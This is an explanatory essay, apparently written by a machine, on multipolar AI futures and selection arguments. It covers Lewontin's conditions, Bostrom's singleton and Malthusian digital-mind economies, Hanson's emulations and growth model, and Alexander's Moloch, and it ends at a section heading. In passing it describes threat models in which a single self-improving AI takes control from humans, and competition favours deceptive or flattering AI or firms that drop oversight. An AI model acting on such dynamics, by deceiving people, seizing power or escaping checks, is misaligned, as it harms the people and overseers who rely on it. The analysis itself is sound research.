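# Multipolar AI scenarios before 2022 and the dating of the revival of selection arguments

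## What is a selection argument, and what would count as its revival?

A selection argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument that differences in how fast variants spread, rather than anyone's intentions, will decide which AI systems or organisations prevail. The reasoning comes from evolutionary biology. If some AI systems gain more users, money or computers than others, and their successors resemble them, the traits that accompany success gradually become widespread, including traits that no developer or user would have chosen for the world as a whole. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) brought such arguments to prominence in writing on AI risk. Jan Kulveit and colleagues followed in 2025 with *Gradual Disempowerment*, on the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover. The philosopher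 Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and David Krueger had all set out related arguments before 2022.

### One power or several

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several powers with advanced AI coexist and none controls the world. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, contrasts it with a unipolar scenario, which has a single superpower. The extreme case of a unipolar scenario is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine,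 or even a moral code that had spread everywhere and whose followers enforced it on one another.

A singleton may contain a great variety of competing agents, as a liberal state does, so variants can spread at different rates under a singleton too, but the singleton can overrule the result. Bostrom listed among the advantages of a singleton its ability to avoid dystopian evolutionary paths by deliberately reshaping the fitness function, the rule that sets which variants multiply. In a multipolar world nobody holds that power alone, so the competitors would have to agree on any such change.

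From about 2000 to 2014, most writing on AI risk started from a scenario dominated by one system. A research group builds an AI that can improve its own design. Each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, so its abilities grow very quickly (the "intelligence explosion") and it leaves every rival behind. It can then stop others from catching up and form a singleton. If its aims differ from those of human beings, they permanently lose control of the future. The best-known statement of this scenario is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) identifies three features of the book's argument: the alignment problem as the source of the risk, a sharp and discontinuous jump in capabilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Selection between rivals has almost no effect in this scenario, since the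 outcome depends on what the one system is trying to achieve. Even in this period, Hanson disputed the sudden jump in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likens, for transhumanists, to Lincoln–Douglas. Bostrom also devoted a chapter of his book to multipolar outcomes.

The remedy for a single system is to give it the right motives. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined an AI as aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021) he used the more exact name "intent alignment". The definition doesn't require competence, so an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if the assistant was trying to do what the employer wanted. Some writers call alignment between one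 operator and one system "single-single alignment". Selection arguments cast doubt on whether this is enough, because even if every system served its owner faithfully, the owners who gave the most ruthless instructions might end up with most of the market.

### Lewontin's conditions

The standard account of what selection requires comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents (inheritance). The 1970 version requires that fitness itself be inherited. His 1980 version, quoted in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007), requires only that the trait be inherited. Neither version requires genes. Lewontin pointed out that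 cultural inheritance would serve as well as Mendelian inheritance, and that the entities could be molecules, organisms, populations or species. Selection also doesn't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

AI systems meet the conditions fairly easily, as Hendrycks later argued at length. Developers offer models that differ in ability, price and restrictions, and customers adapt them further. A new model inherits code, data and design from the one before, and a copy of a trained model inherits everything. Some models have far more running copies than others.

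Firms that use AI are a less clear case. They vary in how much work they automate, mostly stay the same from one year to the next, and grow at different rates. In Critch's story, companies that do not heavily automate their decisions begin to fall behind, which puts pressure on the rest. But firms rarely have offspring. If those that fall behind merely go bankrupt, the mix of firms changes only because some die. Godfrey-Smith discusses such cases as culling, and largely accepts that culling is only part of natural selection. When rivals copy a growing firm, however, its practices reproduce, so it may be more natural to count practices than companies.

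Imitation also blurs the line between selection and ordinary competition. A manager who automates first because she foresees that rivals will automate is responding to an incentive, before any variant has outgrown another. The same is true of two far-sighted states in an arms race. An argument depends on selection only if its conclusion follows even when nobody foresees anything, because those who happened to do what worked now make up most of the population. Many arguments about AI mix the two, and a fair way to test one is to remove the differences in growth, keep the incentives, and see how much of the conclusion still follows.

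A selection argument can apply even when people make choices. Customers choose software as breeders choose dogs, and Godfrey-Smith thinks the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance for biology. The argument does require that many local choices add up to a result that none of the choosers aimed for.

The three conditions do not quite guarantee change, either. Godfrey-Smith works through a numerical example, after the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth varies, richer individuals have more offspring, and the wealth of children tracks that of their parents (with a heritability of 0.74), and yet the population stays exactly as it was. The reason is that offspring also tend to be a little poorer than their parents. The Price equation, a general accounting rule for evolutionary change, separates the two effects:

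ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

Here Z is the trait, Z̄ its average in the population, and w the fitness of an individual relative to the mean. The covariance measures how closely the trait is associated with leaving more offspring. The other term is the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's fitness. AI developers change that term when they train an unwanted behavior out of the next model. If deceptiveness helps a model to sell, but each new version is somewhat more honest than its predecessor, the two effects can cancel. So anyone who argues from selection needs to explain why the covariance would outweigh the corrections.

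### The size of the gap

How quickly one variant displaces another follows from the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, credit to a paper of 1978. For any one variant it reads

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

where x is the variant's share of the population, f its growth rate, and f̄ the average growth rate of the whole population, weighted by shares. In words: a variant's share rises in proportion to its present size and to the margin by which it outgrows the average. When there are only two variants, with growth rates f and g, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f − g), and the ratio of the two shares, x/(1 − x), grows exponentially at the rate f − g. That gap in growth rates is the selection differential in a loose sense of the term. Population geneticists call it the selection coefficient, and keep "selection differential" for the shift in a trait's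 average that selection among parents produces, which is the covariance in the Price equation.

Suppose that a new variant holds 1% of the population and grows 12% a year, while everything else grows 10%. The ratio of its share to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.12/1.10, or about 1.018. (This is yearly compounding, the step-by-step form that *Replicator Dynamics*, an entry at Encyclopedia.com, gives beside the continuous one.) To reach half the population the ratio has to rise 99-fold, which takes

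ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255 years.

After the first decade the share would be about 1.2%, and an observer might well miss the change. If both rates were ten times as high, 120% against 100%, the yearly factor would be 2.20/2.00, or 1.1, and the wait would fall to about 48 years.

The faster variant wins in both cases, if nothing intervenes. But over 255 years, new laws, new technologies or the end of the competing states and firms could intervene, so the size of the gap in growth rates matters as much as its existence. The starting share matters much less. At the slower rates, a variant that begins at 0.1% instead of 1% needs about 383 years, which is only half as long again. Faster AI progress speeds up selection only where it widens the gap, because a boom that lifted both variants by the same factor each year would not change the path of their shares.

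Shorter generations can widen the gap in growth rates. If the 1.8% advantage accrued with each generation of models, and a generation lasted a month, the 255 steps would take about 21 years. Godfrey-Smith makes a related point with two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, but the first type multiplies by 2 each day and the second by about 1.4.

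The gap in growth rates also depends on the environment. Lewontin describes an experiment with RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. With a certain inhibitor in the mixture, the ordinary RNA doubled in 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant in 2.0. At those rates, a mutant that started with a 1% share would reach half in about 26 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. Laws can affect firms in the same way. A fine for deceptive software lowers the growth rate of firms that use it, provided that the authorities catch them.

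Finally, a gap may close as the variant spreads. Leaving aside the case where nothing changes, Hofbauer and Sigmund list three outcomes for two types whose success depends on how common each is: one type drives out the other, both settle into a stable mixture, or whichever starts above some threshold takes over. A sales agent that deceives its customers might prosper while such agents are rare, then lose its advantage once buyers distrust them all. The figures of 255 and 48 years assume a constant gap, which is a strong assumption over such periods.

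### Three things called selection

Writers on AI use the word "selection" for processes that differ in what competes and in who could stop it.

Selection among AI systems in the world acts on models and agents already in use. Those that attract more customers, or that their owners copy more often, become a larger part of the population, and their traits become more common. This process is closest to Lewontin's biological examples.

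Selection among organisations acts on the firms, armies and states that adopt AI, and it can happen even if they all use the same AI. Two companies could buy the same model, and one could check its every decision while the other let it act unchecked. If the careless company grew faster, carelessness would spread. A better-aligned model might not help, because the companies differ in how they use it.

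Selection among candidate policies takes place during training. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose actions from what it observes. A training algorithm repeatedly scores the system's behaviour against an objective and adjusts the policy towards what scored better. This can happen in a laboratory with no rivals, so it fits the single-takeover picture as well as a multipolar world. It is selection in a looser sense, because the algorithm usually revises one policy step by step instead of making many compete, and the designers choose the scoring rule. The worry is that a system can score well without sharing the aim behind the score. Christiano gave the example that evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people have an incentive to maximise it.

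Evidence about one of these processes does not carry over to another. A trait that helps a policy score well in training won't necessarily help a company grow, and the processes can even favour opposite traits. Lewontin gives a biological case, a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*. Inside the cell, the mutant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a cell with only mutant particles dies, so both kinds persist. Similarly, an AI system might spread inside a company by flattering its managers until it ruined the company. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) partly separates the processes. It treats evolutionary pressure as part of the race between corporations and nations, and puts faults internal to AI systems, such as the pursuit of flawed objectives, in a separate category. Lewontin also complained in 1970 that there was an overabundance of theories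 about selection on units other than the individual organism but almost no direct verification, and writers who apply the idea to firms and software face the same problem.

### Telling a break from an acceleration

A revival, strictly speaking, needs an earlier period of interest, a lull and a return. The literature on AI may not have followed that pattern. There was a break if work after 2022 started from something new, or an acceleration if a minority line of work had continued all along and then grew faster. Four tests help decide which of the three descriptions fits.

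The most important of the four questions is whether the later works use the same mechanism as the earlier ones. For any work, one can write down what varies, how it carries over from one version to the next, what makes some variants grow faster, and whether the competitors are AI systems, organisations or policies in training. A later work restates an older argument if these answers match, even if the vocabulary is different. Shared use of words like "competition" and "evolution" does little to show that the arguments are the same if the answers differ.

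Citations are easier to check, but they are also easier to misread. A name in a list of related work shows that an author knew of a predecessor, not that the author built on the predecessor's ideas, and people in a small field pick up ideas in conversation without citing them. Critch gave a fuller acknowledgement. He credited the blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 "ascended economy", a network of companies that operates without humans and gradually comes to disregard their values, along with work by others on races to the bottom in safety standards and on "structural risk". He also explained where some of these fell short of what he had in mind.

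Shared authorship can reveal a connection that the references omit. If people who wrote about multipolar risks before 2022 also wrote or co-wrote the later works, they could easily have carried their earlier ideas into them. But overlap alone is weak evidence, because some is expected in a field with few authors and because authors change their minds.

The last test is whether the later works built on attention that was already rising, which requires evidence from well before 2022. As early as 2019, Adamczewski described a shift away from the argument of *Superintelligence*: Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace had dropped the sudden jump but kept the focus on alignment, and others had proposed AI risks unrelated to alignment. A topic's share of the discussion is a better measure of attention than its number of papers, because writing on AI of every kind multiplied after the release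 of ChatGPT in November 2022, and a topic can gain papers every year while its share shrinks. A share that began rising before 2022 would suggest acceleration, while a flat share followed by a sharp rise would suggest a break.

The tests may well give different results. The same people could propose a new mechanism, or newcomers could rediscover an old one without citing earlier work. In such cases the mechanism should count most, because two arguments with different mechanisms are different arguments, even if they share an author or one cites the other.

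## What did Bostrom expect if no single power took control?

Bostrom expected unchecked competition to wear away much of what people value. He had explained why in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), ten years before *Superintelligence*. There he disputed the assumption that because evolution has so far led to more complex and intelligent forms of life, it leads to ever more worthwhile ones. He described two futures in which complexity and intelligence keep increasing while the things that make life worth living disappear.

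Both futures begin when people can upload their minds by scanning their brains and running them as software. In one, engineers learn to take minds apart into modules, and an upload can hire a specialised module for a task instead of using its own abilities. Modules built to a common standard work with more partners and earn more, so whole human-like minds lose their place in the economy, and perhaps nobody conscious remains. In the other, the workers stay conscious but stop enjoying themselves. People dance, joke and make art because such habits helped their ancestors survive and have children, or at least did little to hinder this. Among uploads, the most successful way to live might be to do repetitive work without a break.

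### Why agents with hobbies could lose

Bostrom called agents who care about such things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. Their rivals put everything into growth. The arithmetic is easy to supply. Suppose that both kinds earn the same return r on their capital, but eudaemonic agents spend a share c of their income on music and friends. Their capital grows at the rate r(1 − c) and their rivals' at r, a gap of rc. If the rivals start with 1% of all capital, they hold half of it after

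ln 99 / (rc) years.

With a return of 3% and a fifth of income spent on hobbies, the change takes about 766 years. The rivals' capital must double about 33 times, whatever the rate of return, so the change would take less than three years if capital doubled every month. Faster growth does speed up selection here, because the cost of the hobbies rises with income.

The eudaemonic agents in this example get richer every year, even as their share shrinks. They die out only if resources are limited, so that one side grows at the other's expense, or if the stronger side can take what the weaker side owns. The example also assumes that they spend from the start. Patient ones could invest everything until the competition ended and enjoy the proceeds afterwards, in which case competition would favour patience rather than indifference to music. Waiting would not help if the competition never ended,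 or if just being able to enjoy music made a mind more expensive to run.

Bostrom's remedy was to change the fitness function, for instance by taxing the growth-only way of life or by preventing such agents from arising. No single country could do this reliably, since it would grow more slowly than countries that did nothing, and its policy would matter less each year. So he argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a coordinated global policy, which requires a singleton. The following year Bostrom added a related case, in which a race to colonise space burns up the "cosmic commons". A model of Hanson's predicts this outcome if there is no singleton.

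### Horses, wages and capital

Chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* reaches the same worry through a longer argument that starts with the labour market. Bostrom assumed light regulation, secure property and a fairly rapid arrival of cheap digital minds, a model he credited mainly to Hanson. Under a singleton, he wrote, nearly everything depends on its values. With several powers, economics, game theory and evolutionary theory can also help predict the outcome.

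Bostrom compared workers to horses. Carriages and ploughs at first made horses more productive, but cars and tractors later replaced the horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, and many of the surplus horses went to meatpackers. Bostrom thought human wages could also fall once machines did nearly every job better and more cheaply, because no employer would pay a person much more than the machine costs. A few jobs might survive because customers prefer a human musician or priest. The number of American horses later recovered to almost 10 million, as richer people took up riding for pleasure. But Bostrom thought the recovery might have been weaker if someone had sold a cheap mechanical horse that looked, felt and behaved like a real one.

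Unlike horses, people own capital. Owners of capital have long received about 30% of total income, and workers the rest. If AI counted as capital and did all the work, the owners' share would approach 100% of a much larger total. If total income grew a hundredfold, capital income would grow more than three hundredfold, so even a small pension fund could become a fortune. People without capital would depend on charity or taxation, and Bostrom noted that about 30% of people in Denmark and Sweden report negative wealth. He also thought that a single rich country could afford a generous income for everyone on Earth.

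The economist Tyler Cowen was more hopeful about wages. *Superintelligence 17*, a post from Katja Grace's 2014–2015 reading group on the book, quotes his prediction that smart machines will always complement human labour. A doctor, for example, would become more of a therapist and motivational coach, and the people who work well with machines would be rich enough to employ the others. The post replies that once a machine can do everything a person can do, it is hard to imagine the person earning more than the machine costs to run. Cowen's prediction therefore depends on there being some work that machines cannot do, or customers who insist on a human.

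### Copying until income equals running cost

The scenario so far assumes a constant population. In a Malthusian condition, the population grows until most people earn only enough to survive and replace themselves. Bostrom thought that this had been the normal state of humanity until the Industrial Revolution, and that the present escape from it is probably temporary. In an essay on the future of humanity, Bostrom (2009) noted that the global population was growing by just over 1% a year, while the economy had grown by an average of about 3% a year over three decades. He added that humans are not in evolutionary equilibrium. People use birth control and seldom volunteer as sperm or egg donors, so a direct desire for as many children as possible would spread if present conditions lasted. Biological evolution would need many generations for this, but in the book he pointed out that a population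 of digital minds could double within minutes and soon use up all the available hardware.

A small example shows where the copying stops. Suppose that 1,000 digital workers each earn $100 a day, and that electricity and the rent of hardware cost $2 a day for each of them. Each time the number of workers doubles, the daily wage falls by a fifth, because the most valuable tasks go first. After n doublings the wage is 100 × 0.8ⁿ dollars. Anyone who pays for another copy makes a profit as long as the wage exceeds $2, and the two become equal after

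n = ln 50 / ln 1.25 ≈ 17.5 doublings.

By then there are about 190 million workers. Reaching that number takes about four months if the population doubles every week. After eight weeks, a person who competes for the same jobs and needs $20 a day can no longer live on the wage. After four months, total pay has risen almost 3,800-fold, from $100,000 to about $380 million a day, but all of it goes on running costs. Cheaper hardware would help the workers only briefly, because it would make more copying profitable.

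Private property could protect some groups from this outcome. Bostrom imagined clans that start with some wealth and follow different policies. Some spend their wealth and fall into poverty. Others reproduce without limit until their members live at subsistence. A third group grows in number more slowly than its capital, so each member becomes richer. If a government takes from these richer clans to support the children and copies of the others, everyone moves closer to subsistence. Even without redistribution, human owners may fall behind. Machines with superhuman skill can find better investments than people who have only money, so machine-owned capital may grow faster.

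### Life in an algorithmic economy

*Superintelligence 18*, the following week's post, summarises the next part of the chapter, on who would live in such an economy. Bostrom suggests that most biological humans might be idle, living meagrely on savings or state support amid technology they could not afford. The post questions this, arguing that people with some investments would do well unless someone stole their property or their own population exploded.

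The workers might be emulations of human brains. Since a copy would cost little, an employer could start one for a single task and switch it off afterwards, which in a sense kills a person. Employers would tend to copy minds that like work and don't object to such treatment. These workers would not necessarily be unhappy, since they would suffer no injury or disease, and cheerful workers may be more productive. But Bostrom could not rule out that the most efficient workers would feel neither pleasure nor interest in what they do.

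He then returned to the outsourcing scenario from 2004. Workers could hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised software, until no distinct individuals remained and perhaps no consciousness either. Bostrom called this society "a Disneyland with no children", because the economy would keep growing and producing new inventions but nobody would benefit.

Under the heading "Evolution is not necessarily up", he explained why past evolution offers no guarantee against such an outcome. Traits that people value evolved because they helped in particular circumstances, and circumstances change. Much art and other display, for example, may have spread because it advertised the performer's health, wealth or skill. A society with reliable auditing could check these qualities more efficiently. One participant in the reading group asked why men don't already court women with a report from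 their accountants. Another answered that the first man to try it would look weird, which sends a bad signal. That may delay the change for a long time, but it gives no reason to expect art to survive among minds with different customs.

### How a singleton could still form later

Bostrom thought a multipolar world might not last. The first machine economy might run on brain emulations, and somebody might then build a synthetic AI that surpassed them. Whoever did so first could gain a decisive advantage, even if nobody had gained one from the earlier transition to emulations.

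A superorganism could also grow large enough to dominate. Bostrom uses the term for a group of digital minds, usually copies of one original, that share a goal so fully that each would sacrifice itself for the others. Human firms and armies have to guard against theft, idleness and disloyalty, which become harder to detect as the organisation grows. A company of loyal copies would have less of this trouble and might keep growing past the size at which an ordinary company stops. A participant in the reading group objected that emulations would inherit the human resistance to working for someone else's benefit, since evolution had weeded out pure altruists. The reply was that the employer might be the worker's own clan of copies. Helping the clan would then be close to helping kin, and clans whose members did so would outgrow the rest.

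The remaining route is a treaty. Rival powers could all gain from avoiding wars, arms races and uncontrolled population growth. Advanced AI might make an agreement easier to enforce, for instance if the parties jointly built a system whose only purpose was to police it. They would have to trust that system's motives, so they would first need to solve the control problem that takes up most of the book. They would also have to agree on how to divide the gains while each hoped for a larger share.

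### Which steps need selection?

Selection plays a smaller part in the chapter than in the 2004 paper. If all variants grew at the same rate but the incentives stayed in place, employers would still choose the cheaper worker. Wages would still fall when machines did the work more cheaply, and capital would still take most of the income.

Most of the Malthusian step also holds, and it depends little on competition among owners. Cheap copying and the wish for profit cause nearly all of the fall in what each worker brings in. If a single company owned every copy in the example above, it would stop adding copies a little earlier, because each additional copy lowers what the others earn. With these figures, it would stop when each worker brought in about $2.95 a day, instead of $2.

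If the minds themselves decide whether to copy, selection matters more when nearly all of them refuse to do so at low wages, since a few exceptions could then eventually fill the world. By contrast, a participant in the reading group described a population in which every mind makes one copy a year and 1% also make an extra copy every ten years. The 99% would double each year while the 1% multiplied by 2.1 on average, so the faster copiers would reach half the population after about 94 years. But if nobody died, the population would have doubled more than 90 times by then, and hardware would have run out long before. Another participant thought that large numbers would be willing to copy from the start, so selection would have little effect.

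The docile workforce is partly intended, since each employer sets out to get an obedient worker. It still counts as selection because nobody has to intend a whole population of them. The process is quick because the employers know what they are looking for.

The loss of enjoyment and consciousness depends most on selection. An unconscious economy can arise without any owner wanting it, if minds without some valuable feature cost less to run and therefore multiply faster. This conclusion assumes that the feature costs something and that engineers can remove it without damaging the work. Nobody knows whether either assumption is true of consciousness. Of Lewontin's conditions for selection, inheritance is easy to meet, but variation may be harder. If every worker is an exact copy of one of a few hundred originals, competition can only select among those originals, and minds stranger than any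 human mind appear only if somebody edits the copies. Bostrom's modules and outsourcing supply this variation, so the argument about consciousness requires more advanced technology than the argument about wages.

A singleton could later form through a treaty or a lead in technology, neither of which requires selection. Superorganisms do involve selection, because the organisations whose members cooperate best outgrow the others.

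### Objections from the reading group

The comments under the two posts raised most of the practical objections. One participant asked whether falling wages would lead people to have fewer children, because they could not afford them, or more, as many did in the past. Another replied that the evolutionary argument seemed clear in the very long run, and that the interesting question was how soon selection would take effect. This commenter guessed "relatively quickly" but admitted to having little evidence. A third suggested that humanity could stay ahead of its own growth by spreading through space. But the volume that settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so a population that kept growing exponentially would eventually outgrow it.

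In the discussion of redistribution, one participant proposed giving legal rights to "citizen units", each made up of one original and all its copies. A unit would have the same votes and basic income whether it had one member or a billion, so its members would have to share these among themselves. This would protect Bostrom's prudent clans from the population growth of others. Critics asked what would happen to copies that had diverged from their original and wanted to leave, and who would protect members from abuse by the rest of the unit. The proposer suggested a yearly quota of new units, tied to economic growth. The more serious objection was that less efficient units would have to defend their property against units that spent everything on competition. The proposer assumed that a monopoly of force would uphold the law, but another participant replied that such a monopoly would bring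 back the singleton.

Someone else expected the society that first built emulations to be so rich and so concerned with ethics that it would guarantee everyone a comfortable life. The reply distinguished what each person would choose if they ruled the world from what people's separate choices produce together. Shared principles help only if people can also coordinate to act on them. The same difficulty of coordination had led Bostrom to the singleton in 2004.

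Participants also disagreed about how long a multipolar period would last, or whether there would be one. One thought it unlikely to arise unless somebody deliberately worked for it, since any state with superintelligence would use it to stop others from building their own. Another replied that this assumes a decisive lead, which nobody might gain if progress were slow and incremental. A third pointed out that emulations could create a multipolar world before anyone had built a superintelligence, although AI research would continue and that world might not last. The timing matters more for selection than for wages, because wages could collapse within months of cheap copying, as in the example above, whereas a small competitive disadvantage from consciousness might need many generations of software to have any effect. If a singleton formed in the meantime, it could preserve whatever its makers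 cared about.

### How readers took it

Scott Alexander responded to the chapter within weeks of the book's publication. In *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), he agreed that brutal competition among minds able to edit themselves would remove whatever was not economically productive, including love, family and art. Hanson thought such a future might not be so bad, and Alexander told him this was crazy. For most of the post, Alexander speculated that the economy might become so regular that it resembled a new kind of physics, in which patterns could copy themselves, evolve and perhaps one day think. He called this speculation crackpottery. He also said he found singleton scenarios more likely.

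Later that month Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", a much longer essay named after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. He collected cases in which competitors sacrifice something they all value because those who refuse will lose. One concerns a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters all the profit disappears. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everybody runs one, everybody earns $700. But an owner who switches his filter off earns $999 and leaves the others with $699, so soon nobody runs a filter. This incentive would exist even if no farm ever grew or failed, so the example doesn't depend on selection. Selection does drive the result in another case, where rats on a rich island have time for art until their numbers reach the limit of the food supply, and then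 those that give up art for survival replace the rest. Alexander treated both as examples of one problem, which made the essay vivid but blurred the distinction between incentives and selection, which matters for AI.

The essay's conclusion was close to Bostrom's in 2004. Alexander thought that technology would remove the limits that had so far protected human values from competition, and he hoped for a "Gardener", a superintelligence with human values that would rule over everything else. So the best-known popular version of the multipolar argument recommended a singleton, and a reader could finish it more convinced that the motives of one system were what mattered. In the reading group, a participant who disputed the argument said that ethics already acts as a distributed gardener, because norms of fairness and justice push people to coordinate. It is uncertain whether that pressure or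 competition will prove stronger.

Most readers nevertheless remembered *Superintelligence* for its single takeover. Multipolar outcomes fill one chapter of fifteen, and none of the three features Adamczewski saw in the book's argument concerns them. *Superintelligence 17* warned that the small space given to multipolar outcomes probably didn't reflect a broader consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. Alexander's essay, however, had a lasting following. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge calls it one of the foundational works for his thinking about worlds with many AIs and says the subject remains fairly underexplored.

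### Digital minds and the law

Bostrom returned to copying in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), written with the researcher Carl Shulman. They repeated the argument that if production of digital minds continues until their wages equal their marginal cost, the wage may be too low for humans, and also for older digital minds that run less efficiently. They added that if digital minds have as strong a claim to a universal basic income as people do, their numbers could quickly exhaust any budget. If a fund paid each person $20 a day, nine digital claimants for every human would cut the payment to $2. A digital population that began equal to the human one and doubled every week would reach that ratio in a little over three weeks. Democracy has the same weakness, because whoever could afford the most copies could win the vote.

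Shulman and Bostrom argued that limits on copying need not be unfair to machines. They imagined people who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Human societies would surely regulate this, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota. Someone who duplicated himself might have to share his one vote with his duplicates. The same rules could apply to digital minds. They also saw room for a generous compromise, since the new economy might be so large that people could do extremely well on 0.01% of its resources.

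The later of the two papers, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), is more explicit about selection. Bostrom and Shulman wrote that unregulated evolution may lead to bad outcomes, and that in any case it would override the values of governments and voters in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run. They warned that consent would not be enough to protect digital workers, because one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted such workers. This argument combines market demand with differences in copying, as Bostrom had done in 2014.

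These papers propose regulating reproduction, whereas the 2004 paper proposed a singleton, but enforcement would still have to reach very far. Bostrom and Shulman wanted society to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. A country that enforced such rules alone would face the old difficulty, since its neighbours could copy minds freely. Bostrom and Shulman date their first draft to 2020, so Bostrom was still working on the politics of copied minds between *Superintelligence* and the arguments of 2023. The date alone does not show that the sentence on evolution was already in that draft.

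## What did Hanson's economy of emulated minds add?

Hanson added an explanation of which minds would multiply. Bostrom took from him the picture of an economy in which cheap copies drive wages down to running costs. But in *If Uploads Come First*, twenty years before *Superintelligence*, Hanson (1994) had also suggested that copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job, and that human values would change quickly as a result.

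### From one brain to a whole profession

Hanson assumed that designing an AI from scratch would be extremely hard, so computers would match the brain's raw power before anyone could program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how small parts of the brain, such as cells and synapses, respond to signals, without understanding how the whole brain works. Engineers could then record every part of one person's brain and run a model of it on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new type of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. The model, which he called an "upload" in 1994 and later an "em" (short for emulation), would behave like the original person.

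A copy of an upload has all the skills of the original and can start work at once, without a childhood or schooling. The number of uploads can therefore grow as fast as factories build computers to run them, provided that somebody pays for the computers.

Hanson gave the example of a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. She agrees to a copy if she expects its life to be worth living. The copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of its wages. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies until the expected wage falls to the lowest she would accept. Even if most uploads refuse to do this, lawyers' wages fall close to the lowest wage that any of the willing few would accept, as long as those few cannot conspire to keep pay high. Many of the original lawyers lose their work although there are more lawyers than before, and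 a large fraction of the profession consists of copies of one person.

The last stage of this fall in wages depends on selection. Hanson conceded that few people who would make productive uploads would work for bare subsistence, so if typical values stayed fixed, copying would stop before wages fell that far. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 uploads refuse to make copies for less than $50 a day, and the last will accept $3. When pay drops below $50, only her copies still multiply. If their number doubles every week, they outnumber the other 999 after ten weeks, and her attitude to work is the most common even though nobody has changed their mind.

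Hanson expected investors to speed this up, because their foresight would work faster than blind evolution. Lenders would look for capable people with unusually pliable values, since they would be most likely to repay.

Hanson expected selection to favour, in the long run, lineages of uploads that got the highest return on their money. These would keep whatever leisure made them more productive, so he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves for the pleasure of it would be numerous for a while and then lose out, because their copies earned too little. He also expected attitudes to death to change, because some profitable ventures call for a copy that will probably go broke and lose its hardware. An upload who compares that to forgetting a party at which he was drunk can take more of these gambles than one who regards it as dying, so the first attitude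 would spread.

### A growth model without selection

Four years later, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced a formal analysis of the economics. The paper that followed, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, covers any machine that can replace a human worker, whether it is an upload or a program that someone wrote from scratch. Its simplest model starts from

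Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where Y is output, A the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Labour is the sum of human workers and intelligent machines. While intelligent machines are too expensive, nobody builds any, and wages rise with output per person. Once a machine costs no more than the labour it replaces is worth, investors build them in large numbers, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices.

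Steady growth in this model follows the formula

growth = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of technology, h the growth of the human population, and p the rate at which computers become cheaper. Hanson set a at 1% a year and h at 1.5%, and let computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7%. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. When intelligent machines take over the work, labour's weight of 0.25 moves from α to γ, because labour now gets cheaper and more plentiful as computers do. Growth becomes

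(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) / 0.23 ≈ 45% a year,

and output doubles in 18 months. If customers insist on humans for some services, so that a weight of 0.05 stays with human labour, the doubling time is 27 months, and human wages rise with output after all.

Hanson used a more detailed version to explain why two centuries of rising wages are poor evidence about the future. When machines do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human jobs more valuable, and this effect reverses only when machines do most jobs. The reversal could come fast. In one example, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

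All the intelligent machines in the model are identical, so selection has no variation to act on. Wages collapse anyway, and people who own a fixed share of capital still get richer. The model therefore separates the economic part of Hanson's argument from the evolutionary part more cleanly than any thought experiment.

### A thousand originals

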